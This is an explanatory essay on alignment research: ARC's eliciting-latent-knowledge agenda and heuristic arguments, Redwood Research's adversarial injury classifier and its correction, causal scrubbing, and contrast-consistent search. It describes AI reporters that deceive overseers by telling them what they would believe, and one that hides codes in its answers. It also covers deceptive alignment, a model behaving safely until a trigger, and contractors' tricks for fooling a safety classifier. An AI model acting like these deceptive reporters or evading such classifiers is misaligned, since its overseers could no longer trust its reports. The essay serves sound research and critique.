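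The natural first attempt is to add a part to the network, called the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope its answers stay honest in harder ones.

Two different reporters would score perfectly in this training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. In simple cases people are right, so the two reporters agree. When a trick fools the people as well as the camera, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Nothing in the training favours the direct translator. If people mislabel even a few examples, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

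### The builder and the breaker

ARC describes its method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker then describes an imaginary world in which the proposal might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people label the examples. The builder states which reporter they hope to get in that world, and the breaker describes a bad one that training could produce instead. The builder can reply that the world is inconsistent or that training would avoid the bad reporter. If the reply fails, the builder must revise or drop the proposal.

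The breaker must describe a clear case in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly false answer, and knows the answer is false. A model meets all three conditions if it predicts a good video *because* it will replace the diamond with a fake, and then answers that the diamond is still there.

But the breaker does not have to show that the imagined world is likely. In most of ARC's examples, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. Christiano and colleagues accept that a real network would be much messier, but they would still find it odd if a method worked on messy networks and failed on such a simple one.

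After losing the first round, the builder might train the reporter on more difficult examples. One person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person, the observer. The operator supplies the correct answers because they know what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that people could discover. The operator exploits one of them, while the observer thinks of only three others and sees nothing wrong. Training would then penalize a reporter that imitated the observer, because its answer would be wrong.

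The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter passes the training but still fails when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows. The builder can give people AI assistants to extend their knowledge, but the breaker can reply that teaching people everything the predictor knows might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. ARC wants a method that adds little to the cost of ordinary training, because developers might not pay for an expensive one.

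### Charging the reporter for late information

After several rounds like this, ARC concluded that better examples were not enough and looked for ways to penalise a bad reporter for how it reaches its answers. One proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor has to compute what happens to the diamond before it can finish the video, so a reporter that relies on the finished video is suspect.

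Suppose the predictor takes 100 steps. By step 60 it has computed whether the diamond is safe, and at step 100 it completes the video. The direct translator can answer after step 60. The human simulator has to wait until step 100, since a late clue might change what a person believes. For example, a thief might put a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen might rip an hour later. The builder therefore penalises the reporter for each step of the predictor's work that it uses. The builder also penalises the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read the inputs at step 1 and redo everything itself. The direct translator now appears to get the smaller penalty, so training should favour it.

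The breaker looks for a way to be dishonest that takes less computation. If the predictor is huge, every step takes a lot of computation, so the reporter does better if it stops as soon as it can justify an answer. An honest reporter stops when it can show that the diamond is safe, while a dishonest one stops when it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. In an ordinary training case, it might be clear by step 40 that the video will satisfy people, but only by step 60 that the diamond is safe. Both reporters give the right answer, but the dishonest one uses 40 steps and the honest one uses 60.

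Then a competent robber arrives and tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond. The robber will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, the theft is still undecided, but it is already certain that people will see nothing wrong. The bad reporter stops at that point and answers that the diamond is safe.

This defeats the proposal as stated, although real training might rarely find the shortcut. ARC was less sure about a related proposal that simply penalised slow reporters. It thought a clever choice of training examples might make that proposal work, and left the question open for other researchers.

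### The prize of 2022

ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new proposals, with a deadline of 15 February 2022. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a forum post encouraging people to enter, explained that the contest was mostly a way to find researchers to hire. ARC then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entries to address any counterexample ARC had already posted, so entrants could learn from each other's failed proposals.

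In the first round, ARC assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Sam Marks won the largest award, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another, later became ARC's vice-president of research.

ARC received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive all the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then published new counterexamples to the winning ideas, grouped into families.

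| Proposal | How a bad reporter gets round it | Award for the best entries |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that change when the real state of the vault changes | It uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and picks any story that fits the video | Honourable mention |
| Penalise a reporter that would help another model predict what people believe | It simulates people in a scrambled form that no other model can use | Honourable mention |
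| Reward answers that help a second AI do its job | It hides a code in answers that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon | Prize, if the proposal blocked simpler codes |
| Require answers to change little when the predictor's state changes little | The predictor stores facts as sentences, so adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor adopts a new way of representing the world, and the reporter simulates people for that part | Prize |

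A prize therefore meant that a proposal had forced the breaker to assume something worse about the world than before, not that ARC thought the proposal would work. One winning family of proposals compressed the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter, and ARC was not certain that its own counterexample to them was computationally feasible.

ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how similar the entries would be. The 197 proposals therefore contained far fewer than 197 independent ideas, perhaps because everyone had started from the same report.

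ARC also both produced the counterexamples and judged the entries. It apologised for "many fuzzy judgment calls" and for slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest, and it had no time to correct mistakes. Because ARC published its counterexamples, people could object to them. One entrant argued that the counterexample to their family of proposals did not apply to their own. ARC agreed that the idea seemed more promising than some of the others, but suggested that something like the early-stopping reporter might defeat it.

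### Why a plausible story was enough

ARC's standard rules out methods that might work. Some readers would have preferred to rank the proposals by how likely they were to succeed, which is what someone who had to choose a method tomorrow would want to know.

Christiano and colleagues replied to this objection in advance. They feared that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent another. Any method that depends on people outsmarting the AI has this weakness. They also thought the worst case might be easier to work on, because researchers can test ideas against very simple imagined systems without waiting for experiments. Researchers would then run experiments on the ideas that held up on paper.

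That is a good reason for a small team to look for a method that always works, but it does not show that the rejected methods are useless. Christiano and colleagues wrote that nobody had thoroughly explored even some of the simplest approaches, which would probably play a part in any practical attempt. Wrong rejections under this standard are also hard to detect because nobody builds the rejected idea, whereas an experiment will probably reveal the error if ARC wrongly accepts one.

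A later proof supported ARC's informal reasoning in one important case. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback in training is correct. Its example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. The developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind, but they have no measurements of sunshine. When asked about sunshine, the AI could give its own best guess or the answer the developers would mark as correct. If the developers' scoring depends only on what they can observe, an AI that simulates the scoring can do just as well as an honest one, even when circumstances change, so a training method based only on performance cannot choose between them.

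In 2021, about four and a half years before the theorem, ARC wrote in a single sentence that using information beyond behaviour seemed necessary. The theorem rules out certainty that a network is honest, but the network might still turn out honest by luck or because honesty is simpler to learn. The theorem also does not cover methods that examine the inside of the network, such as ARC's penalties or contrast-consistent search, a later attempt to find a model's beliefs in its internal activity.

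### From ELK to heuristic arguments

In its 2021 report, ARC expected significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards "a clear sense of why the problem is hard". By November 2022, ARC had turned to anomaly detection, which it described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. This method would flag any case where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will be visible but the explanation is unusual, such as a tampered camera. The method would avoid the need to train an honest reporter, but it relies on defining an explanation precisely enough for a computer to use.

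ARC hoped that heuristic arguments would provide this definition. They resemble the reasoning mathematicians use to predict a result they have not proved. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about one time in 190. Adding up the corresponding chances for all larger numbers gives an infinite total, so the argument predicts infinitely many such pairs. The same argument predicts infinitely many prime pairs *n* and *n* + 1, but that prediction fails once we take into account that one of the two numbers is always even. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument gives a best estimate that a new consideration can overturn.

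ARC's paper "Formalizing the presumption of independence" attempted to state rules for such arguments. On a podcast, Xu and Filan (2023) discussed the paper and the hope that it would lead to a mathematical definition of an anomaly. Another ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, argued that once researchers have a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check one, finding explanations becomes a search problem with an easily computed score. Gradient descent might then find them, although no person could read the result.

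All this assumes that explanations exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a "no-coincidence principle", the idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) gives the example of Chebyshev's bias, in which primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understood roughly why, though at the time they could prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

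### A conjecture for others to refute

Gowers's principle is too vague to refute, so ARC replaced it with a precise claim about circuits. A reversible circuit scrambles strings of bits and always gives different outputs for different inputs. If the strings are 3*n* bits long, 2^(2*n*) inputs end in *n* zeros. If the circuit scrambled these inputs at random, each of their outputs would have a 1/2^*n* chance of also ending in *n* zeros, so about 2^*n* of them would. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about 1,000 of them should keep those zeros. The probability that none does is roughly e^(−1,024), which is practically zero.

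A circuit with no such input would be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC conjectured that every such circuit has a short explanation. More exactly, it conjectured that there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a string of advice, accepts every circuit with this property when given some reasonably short advice, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. Without the second condition, a program that accepted everything would make the conjecture trivially true.

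Researchers at ARC publicly discussed what could prove them wrong. Hilton wrote that they would have to abandon the conjecture if random circuits often turned out to have the property, because having it would no longer be a coincidence. A critic looking for a single circuit that has the property for no reason faces a difficulty, because a proof that the circuit has the property is itself a reason of sorts. Neyman, another ARC researcher, suggested that a critic could instead show that every checking program must miss some circuit, without identifying the circuit.

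Such a disproof would be very hard. Random circuits rarely have the property, so if every circuit with the property had a short proof that it did, a program that checked those proofs would satisfy the conjecture. A disproof would therefore show that some of these proofs cannot be short, which would imply that P is not equal to NP and settle a famous open question in computer science. Critics could still refute the conjecture by relying on other unproven assumptions, but outsiders may not be able to test it soon, even though it is stated precisely.

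A few outsiders took it up anyway. Within about a month, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) showed that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Another outsider tried to refute several versions in a set of personal notes, *refuting NCP*, and later marked some of the evidence as not counting. The author expected the principle to hold for many systems for "dumb reasons" but to fail in general.

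### Matolcsi's doubts about the agenda

The most detailed criticism came from David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who had worked on the agenda. He was at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in its larger plans. ARC supported him in writing up his objections. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) puts the chance that the ambitious plan works at about 0%, while he says ARC's researchers usually gave 10–20%. He was nervous about his figure, but explained that if he raised it merely to avoid overconfidence, he would have to keep working there because of the stakes.

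Matolcsi's biggest worry was what ARC called empirical regularities. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appear together in its training data. They appear together because of American political history, which lies outside the model, so an explanation of the model should take the pairing as given. But if researchers can take any fact as given, they might do the same with "the model behaves nicely when asked to", which is what they need to explain. Matolcsi did not see how ARC would decide which facts could be taken as given.

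ARC planned to give the search for explanations a limited budget and a score that favoured the important parts. Matolcsi replied with the example of a model that encodes the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A good explanation of the two facts would include gravity, so a search that rewarded good explanations might waste its budget rediscovering Newton's physics and never reach the part of the model that hides a deception.

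He also doubted the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Most mathematicians believe it, but ARC's researchers had looked for a simple reason why it would be true and found none. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed the reason. Matolcsi called this awkward for the foundation of an alignment agenda, though one unexplained example is only weak evidence against the principle.

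His account also shows how little of ARC's thinking was public. Soon after joining, he noticed that many of the key questions were not written down, and he offered to write them up. He kept postponing it because he could never present the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. ARC had no rule against publishing, but its most important assumptions stayed mostly in the heads of two people, so an outsider who had read every ARC paper could not have written this critique.

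### ARC's replies in 2025 and 2026

ARC announced the posts on its own website. One ARC researcher replied that the best case for the research was a more limited goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks. Such a theory, the researcher said, would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this required solving the problem of empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the researcher decided that Matolcsi was basically right about any realistic use in alignment, and came to think that both problems were worth working on in parallel.

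In 2026, someone who had returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, gave a longer reply. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as unexplained regularities, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. If a model becomes 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC should be able to predict that figure from the model's internal numbers more accurately than by playing out games. Only facts about the outside world, such as "Obama" following "Barack", may remain unexplained. This exception does not cover "the model always behaves nicely", because as a fact about the data it would be about as complicated as the model itself.

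This answers the question of where to draw the line much better than ARC's earlier position did. It also means that if ARC cannot explain a chess program, it can no longer blame an empirical regularity. But ARC admits in its reply that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious. The changes also move the difficulty to the earlier steps without removing it. A critic's inside knowledge is useful for only a short time if the plan keeps changing, and Matolcsi, who thanked ARC for the update, no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

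### Competing with sampling

ARC has recently tested some of its methods against alternatives. Hilton described one set of these experiments in a talk, *Low probability estimation*. His team tried to estimate how often a small language model would produce a very rare output. Such estimates matter because a model might behave well in every test and then become dangerous when, for example, it detects that the year is 2032. ARC's methods, which use the model's internal numbers, beat ordinary sampling, but more sophisticated methods that only run the model did better still.

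The team then moved to simpler networks with random weights and to ARC's conjecture that a method can match sampling without using the cases it has checked to predict the rest. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle and illustrates such a method with the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose that among 1,000 numbers chosen at random, 530 score +1 and 470 score −1. Sampling gives an average of 60/1,000, or 0.06. The other method starts from an average of zero, treats the scores as unrelated, and adjusts only for the numbers it has checked. Its estimate is 60/2^30, or about 0.00000006, which is much closer to the true average because that average is very near zero.

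The same caution would stop researchers from concluding that a model is safe because it passed 1,000 tests. The method can also be badly wrong if its starting presumption is false. ARC is betting that some structure would then explain the error, and that someone could find that structure and supply it to the method.

Neyman wrote in November 2025 that ARC was progressing faster than at any time since he started there as an intern in 2022. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by an outside visitor, reports that ELK had made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on existing models. The new work suits outsiders better, and in 2026 ARC launched a second contest with a prize pool of at least $100,000 (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Entrants receive the weights of a random network and try to estimate each neuron's average activity more accurately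 than sampling does with a similar amount of computation.

A computer can score these entries, whereas in 2022 ARC had to judge whether an imagined failure was plausible. The contest page on AIcrowd also discloses a weakness in ARC's own methods, which beat sampling for wide networks but break down as networks get deeper. One entrant posted a list of 69 abandoned ideas, with the measurements that ruled out each one.

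### Quick verdicts on proposals, a slow one on the agenda

ARC's method lets it reject individual proposals quickly. On 31 December 2021, 17 days after the ELK report appeared, Christiano posted counterexamples to ideas from four outside researchers. In its 2022 contest, ARC assessed almost 200 more proposals within a few months. Nearly five years after the report, neither ARC nor its critics have shown whether the agenda as a whole can succeed.

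A counterexample rules out one algorithm, or at best a family of them, but does not show that the problem is unsolvable. The ELK report described a negative result for the whole problem as a test case that defeats every algorithm anyone can think of and makes it doubtful that ELK is possible at all. ARC does not seem to have announced such a case. It moved from training honest reporters to detecting anomalies, then to formal explanations and then to random networks. Each move had a sensible reason, but it meant that evidence against the previous approach no longer clearly counted against the new one.

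Few outsiders are in a position to press for a judgment on whether the approach works. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a review of the field, estimates that between one and ten people work on it full time. Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed, and would change his mind, if a single method could explain several small networks trained on different tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. If a method explained only one network, he would want to see the details.

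In 2021 ARC expected to know within a year whether it was making progress on ELK, and Christiano's forecast of six to twelve months for the current bet sounds similar. This time ARC can compare its score with that of sampling, so a failure on trained networks should be easier to recognise. But success would settle only part of the plan. The researcher who wrote ARC's 2026 overview reports that ARC has spent very little time on real-world data. He thinks deciding what behaviour to reward is the most neglected part of the agenda, and expects it to be years before ARC can test its techniques for that part.

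## Redwood Research's correction of its own result

Redwood Research chose its first alignment project in mid-2021, following a proposal by Christiano. It wanted to use adversarial training against rare but disastrous failures that ordinary tests miss. Redwood would pay people to find inputs on which a model failed, train the model on them, and repeat the search. ARC, by contrast, would soon study training methods by imagining cases in which they fail.

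Redwood practised on fan fiction, with injuries as an arbitrary stand-in for catastrophes. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next, and the system had to avoid any sentence in which a person or animal suffered a new injury. Contractors could recognise an injury fairly easily. Nobody could define one with a formula, and the same is probably true of real catastrophes.

### Training and attacking the classifier

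*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. The language model generated a sentence, and a separate network, the classifier, scored how likely it was to describe or imply a new injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. Contractors labelled about 166,000 passages to train the first classifier, and roughly 10% of these contained an injury.

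Contractors then tried to fool the classifier. They wrote passages on a web page that showed its score, and could submit a passage if it scored below 5% but they believed that someone in it got hurt. This gave Redwood 1,492 training examples, which GPT-3, a much larger language model, reworded into 12,514 more. Later the contractors got better tools for editing passages that contained an injury. They could click on a word to see plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score, and highlighting showed which words were most worth changing. They produced 4,904 more training examples this way.

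In one passage that fooled the first classifier, the narrator insists on being fine. Someone tells the narrator to look at their hand, and when the narrator asks why, the other person replies, "It's your only one!" A human reader immediately understands that the narrator is missing a hand, although the passage never explicitly mentions an injury.

A classifier that rejected everything would be safe but useless, so Redwood also asked contractors to compare the quality of filtered and unfiltered stories. It found that it could reject a third of the proposed sentences with almost no loss of quality, which allowed it to set a very strict threshold.

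| Measure | First classifier | After all the adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in random stories after filtering (2.4% without it) | about 0.003% | about 0.002% |
| Time to find a failure with the tools | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without them | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The first classifier achieved the impressive drop from 2.4% to 0.003% with the strict threshold alone, so adversarial training did not cause it. The random test set had about 100,000 passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of those. These counts are too small to show whether one version was better than another. If a classifier misses two, the usual 95% interval for its true average number of misses runs from about 0.2 to 7.

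Higher reliability would have been expensive even to measure. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, a team would have to test about three million random passages and find no failures. Redwood estimated that labelling 30,000 passages cost about $10,000, so such a test would cost around $1 million.

Attack times, which are better evidence about adversarial training, roughly doubled. Without the tools, they increased by a factor of 2.2 (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). In one index of conference papers, the abstract of *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, 2022) still describes this increase as a tripling.

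### From announcement to correction

When Redwood announced the results in May 2022, it wrote that adversarial training had made the classifiers significantly harder to break. It described the work as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive alignment much less likely. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later.

In the announcement, Redwood also praised the attack tools, saying that finding one failure by random sampling would have cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tools could find one for about $8. A reader objected that contractors without the tools would also do far better than random sampling, and Redwood agreed. In its follow-up experiments, the tools made contractors about twice as fast, at least at finding the mild failures that they usually found.

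Another reader, evidently the forum's Oliver Habryka, asked whether the project had worked at all. He had hoped that training would make it impossible for an unassisted person to produce a failure, but he could see from Redwood's published figures that it had only doubled the time attackers needed. A member of the team replied that they too had hoped for more, but considered the classifier quite robust compared with ordinary models. They guessed that finding a clear failure without the tools would take at least several hours, though nobody had tried it on the final version. Contractors later took 44 minutes on average, which makes the guess look optimistic but doesn't quite refute it, because many of the failures they found were borderline.

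Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, called the results "a little bit disappointing" in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast episode released on 21 August. The team had hoped for many nines of reliability (99.9% is three nines), but adversarial training had not measurably improved the classifier on ordinary stories. He also thought that kinds of attack the contractors had not tried would probably still work.

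On 17 September, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), published the public correction, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the tone of the announcement had been too positive and that Redwood regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. Redwood put a similar notice at the top of the announcement. It also added a note that it no longer fully stood by some of its more theoretical claims, but it did not withdraw the measurements.

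The post included a new and much worse failure. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, had used the tools for about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1%, although the injury was obvious. Redwood had originally wanted a system that, as far as it could tell, never let an injury through.

### Whose doubts came first

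The team had its own doubts, but criticism from outside the team seems to have prompted the correction. In their 2026 podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that several people complained about the announcement, "most helpfully, Holden", and that Redwood wrote the second post in response. Holden Karnofsky had close ties to Redwood. He was then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's largest funder, and apparently sat on Redwood's board.

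It is harder to say who first thought the results were weak. Redwood's leaders had decided in late 2021 that the project was going well, which Shlegeris now calls premature. By the time they published, the researchers knew attack times had only doubled, and their reply to Habryka shows they had wanted more. They may have been disappointed for months. The critics did change how Redwood described the results in public, which took about four months.

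Shlegeris, who was not closely involved in the release, blames the overstatement partly on competition for staff. Anthropic had recently started, the two organisations wanted to hire the same people, and Redwood felt it had to look strong and competent. He regrets this and thinks higher standards of honesty would have attracted the right people anyway. Habryka later praised the correction and said he knew of no similar mistake by Redwood since.

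### Redwood's own explanations

Ziegler's September post gives several reasons for the weak result, including that the classifier was too small to learn much from its roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. At an ordinary 50% threshold, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages in a validation set as harmless, although contractors had marked most such passages as injurious.

The contractors' instructions were another problem. Redwood had asked them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote passages that barely counted as injurious. In a typical one, a character mentions how easy "it" looked yesterday, and the reader has to work out that she means cutting someone's throat. Training on such indirect references did not teach the classifier to catch descriptions of exploding eyes.

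Redwood also updated the classifier only once while the contractors were using the tools, so the contractors could reuse a trick that worked. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of these attacks, which would make it more likely to flag them without making it better at detecting injuries in other text. If so, even the doubling overstates the improvement.

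His last reason was that a weak model can let an injury through simply because it misunderstands the sentence, whereas the catastrophes Redwood feared, such as an AI feeding false data to its operators, take a lot of skill. A larger model would have scored better, but researchers would have learned little about alignment from it. One reader gave the exploding-eyes passage to GPT-3, which got it wrong when asked directly but right when told to go through the text step by step. Thomas pointed out that he had built the passage to fool Redwood's classifier, so another model's success was not surprising.

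Because the failure had so many possible causes, Ziegler did not think Redwood had demonstrated a negative result about adversarial training. The experiment showed only that a fairly careless attempt at a hard version of the problem fails. Outsiders still learned far more from it than they did from MIRI about its 2017 programme. Another team could try a larger model, different instructions for the attackers or more frequent updates.

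Redwood moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check, because it expected to learn faster from them. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised this work, later wrote that Redwood stopped after several months of less progress than it had wanted. He thought it should have stopped after one or two.

### How causal scrubbing tests an explanation

Other people at Redwood had been working on interpretability since late 2021, and they wanted to know how good their explanations of networks were. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues complain in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that the field had done little work on this question. Redwood published its answer in December 2022.

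Suppose a small network determines whether a string of brackets is balanced, as in "(())". A researcher proposes that part A checks whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, part B checks whether any bracket closes too early, and part C does nothing relevant.

If this is right, the researcher should be able to replace A's activity on "(())" with its activity on "))((", because both strings have equal numbers of each bracket. B's activity can come from "(((", where nothing closes too early, and C's can come from any string. The network should still classify "(())" as balanced. If its answers get worse over many such swaps, the explanation has left something out, perhaps that C was measuring the length of the string.

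The method turns this into a score. Suppose the network's average error is normally 0.1, rises to 0.7 when the researcher shuffles everything, and is 0.4 after the swaps the explanation allows. The explanation then recovers (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.1), or 50%, of the network's performance. In *Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood's researchers applied the method to a real bracket-checking network and to induction, a small language model's ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

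Researchers elsewhere pointed out that a wrong explanation can score well if its errors cancel out. If the swaps lower the error from 0.1 to zero on half the strings and raise it to 0.2 on the other half, the average is still 0.1 and the explanation scores 100%, even though it is wrong about every string. Checking each string separately would reveal this. The method also cannot always distinguish a vague explanation from a more detailed one that predicts the same answers.

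Low scores can also mislead. Redwood's researchers noted that some scoring methods penalise an explanation for leaving out noise in the network that nobody may care about. A low score is therefore good evidence that an explanation is incomplete, but weaker evidence that it misses anything important.

### Leaving interpretability

Redwood used causal scrubbing to test explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, and the scores were unimpressive. Shlegeris says this shook the team, which had believed some of the explanations were good. By then Greenblatt had reached a similar view by studying how very small language models choose between "is" and "was". He had picked this choice because it matters a lot to the models' overall accuracy, not because it looked easy to explain. He found many small rules and corrections to those rules, such as one model giving a word slightly more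 weight if it had a capital letter. He could find no simple way to write them all down, and the only way he saw to reproduce the model's predictions was to train another model.

Greenblatt concluded that interpretability researchers often find a real mechanism without checking how much of the behaviour it accounts for. He never published most of this work, so other researchers could not check whether the models were messy or only looked that way because of how he broke them down. He admits that his methods had flaws and that the results might not fully apply to larger models.

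He and Shlegeris also listed the safety problems that understanding a network's internals might solve. For almost every one, they could think of an easier approach that did not require the kind of explanation they had been trying to produce. In hindsight, both think Redwood should probably not have worked on interpretability at all.

Other groups saw many of the same difficulties and carried on. Google DeepMind, for example, made its own bet on sparse autoencoders. Shlegeris attributes the difference partly to temperament. Redwood's leaders kept comparing their results with their original goal, while other researchers were more willing to look for something useful in whatever they had found. He now thinks interpretability is worthwhile, but for different reasons from the ones Redwood started with.

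Redwood took longer to explain this change publicly than it had taken to correct the classifier announcement. It doesn't seem to have published a post-mortem of its interpretability work at the time, and the podcast that describes these doubts came out three years later. There was no misleading announcement for anyone to complain about, and a team can stop a project without telling anyone that the project failed.

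### The anonymous critique of 2023

The anonymous critics who assessed Conjecture in June 2023 had assessed Redwood first, at the end of March. They reported that Redwood was moving away from interpretability and did not plan to continue its current agenda beyond the next six months. Yet Redwood had just brought in 30 to 50 junior people for a programme on these methods. Shlegeris's doubts in December date from a break in that programme.

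The critics called the failure of the injury classifier "wholly unsurprising". Researchers had been trying to make networks robust for almost a decade, and even the best image classifiers got more than half of their answers wrong when an attacker made barely visible changes to the pictures. Redwood had let its attackers write anything they liked, which is harder to defend against. The critics thought that a better literature search and conversations with specialists could have saved a lot of time and money, and they blamed a shortage of senior machine learning researchers at Redwood.

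Steinhardt disagreed about how predictable the failure was. He said that anyone could tell such a story about any ambitious project after it failed, and that people had advised him against many of his most successful projects for the same reason. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but had taken too long to notice that its methods were not working. The critics replied that they had not meant to attack the choice of problem, and they changed their text to make this clear. Steinhardt also confirmed part of their case, recalling that the team was stuck for weeks on an obstacle other researchers already knew about.

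Redwood replied that work on image classifiers was the wrong comparison. The closest earlier projects had collected text that people wrote to fool language models, and one published model from that work had seemed much easier to fool than Redwood's. That may be true, but it does not help much with the original goal of a system with no findable failures.

The critics also complained that Redwood had never written up much of its research. Some of them had seen unpublished work and thought it was generally weaker than what Redwood had released. They estimated that a write-up takes 10–20% of a project's time, and said it would have let other groups learn from the results. Redwood had little financial reason to write up more, because staff from its main funder worked in the same building and already knew what it was doing. Greenblatt's study of "is" and "was" seems to support the critics' complaint,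 since even a messy write-up would have given outsiders something to test.

### Adversarial training since the classifier

AI companies now do work similar to Redwood's project. They train classifiers to stop chatbots from answering dangerous questions, have people or other models look for ways past them, and train the classifiers again. Anthropic calls its version constitutional classifiers. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, whether Redwood's paper had helped with it, and learned that the paper had had little influence.

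Greenblatt thinks Redwood could perhaps have built something like this itself in 2022 or 2023. Shlegeris says Redwood's definition of failure was artificial, and that the team wasn't thinking of language models as systems that answer questions. He also wishes Redwood had assumed its first attempt would go badly and started with a one-month project.

The newer classifiers rely much more on attacks written by AI models and, as far as Greenblatt knows, were built with less sophisticated tools than Redwood gave its contractors. He believes Anthropic's simpler methods worked well enough for its purposes. That is an easier standard than the one Redwood set itself, partly because real attackers cannot see which replacement word would lower the classifier's score. Neither he nor Shlegeris describes a system in which determined attackers with tools like Redwood's can find no failures. Redwood now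 lists AI control, which includes ways of monitoring AI systems that may be trying to cause harm, among its main areas of work.

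## Google DeepMind's negative results on two methods

Google DeepMind published negative results on two methods for finding out what a language model knows from its internal activity. In December 2023, its researchers refuted a method that another group had proposed a year earlier. In March 2025, its interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, the team's main bet, had done worse than a much simpler tool.

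### A search for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to learn what a model knows even when its answers are false. A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one that learns to please raters may make errors the raters can't detect. This was ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but Burns and colleagues thought they could make progress on it with existing models.

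Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researchers feed both texts to the model and record its internal activity for each as a list of numbers. They then subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" texts from the activity for each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word no longer separates the two groups. The main remaining difference within each pair should be that one text is true and the other false.

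A linear probe then turns each list of numbers into a probability that the text is true. It multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the probe which texts are true. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

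The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which discourages the probe from setting both near 0.5.

| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
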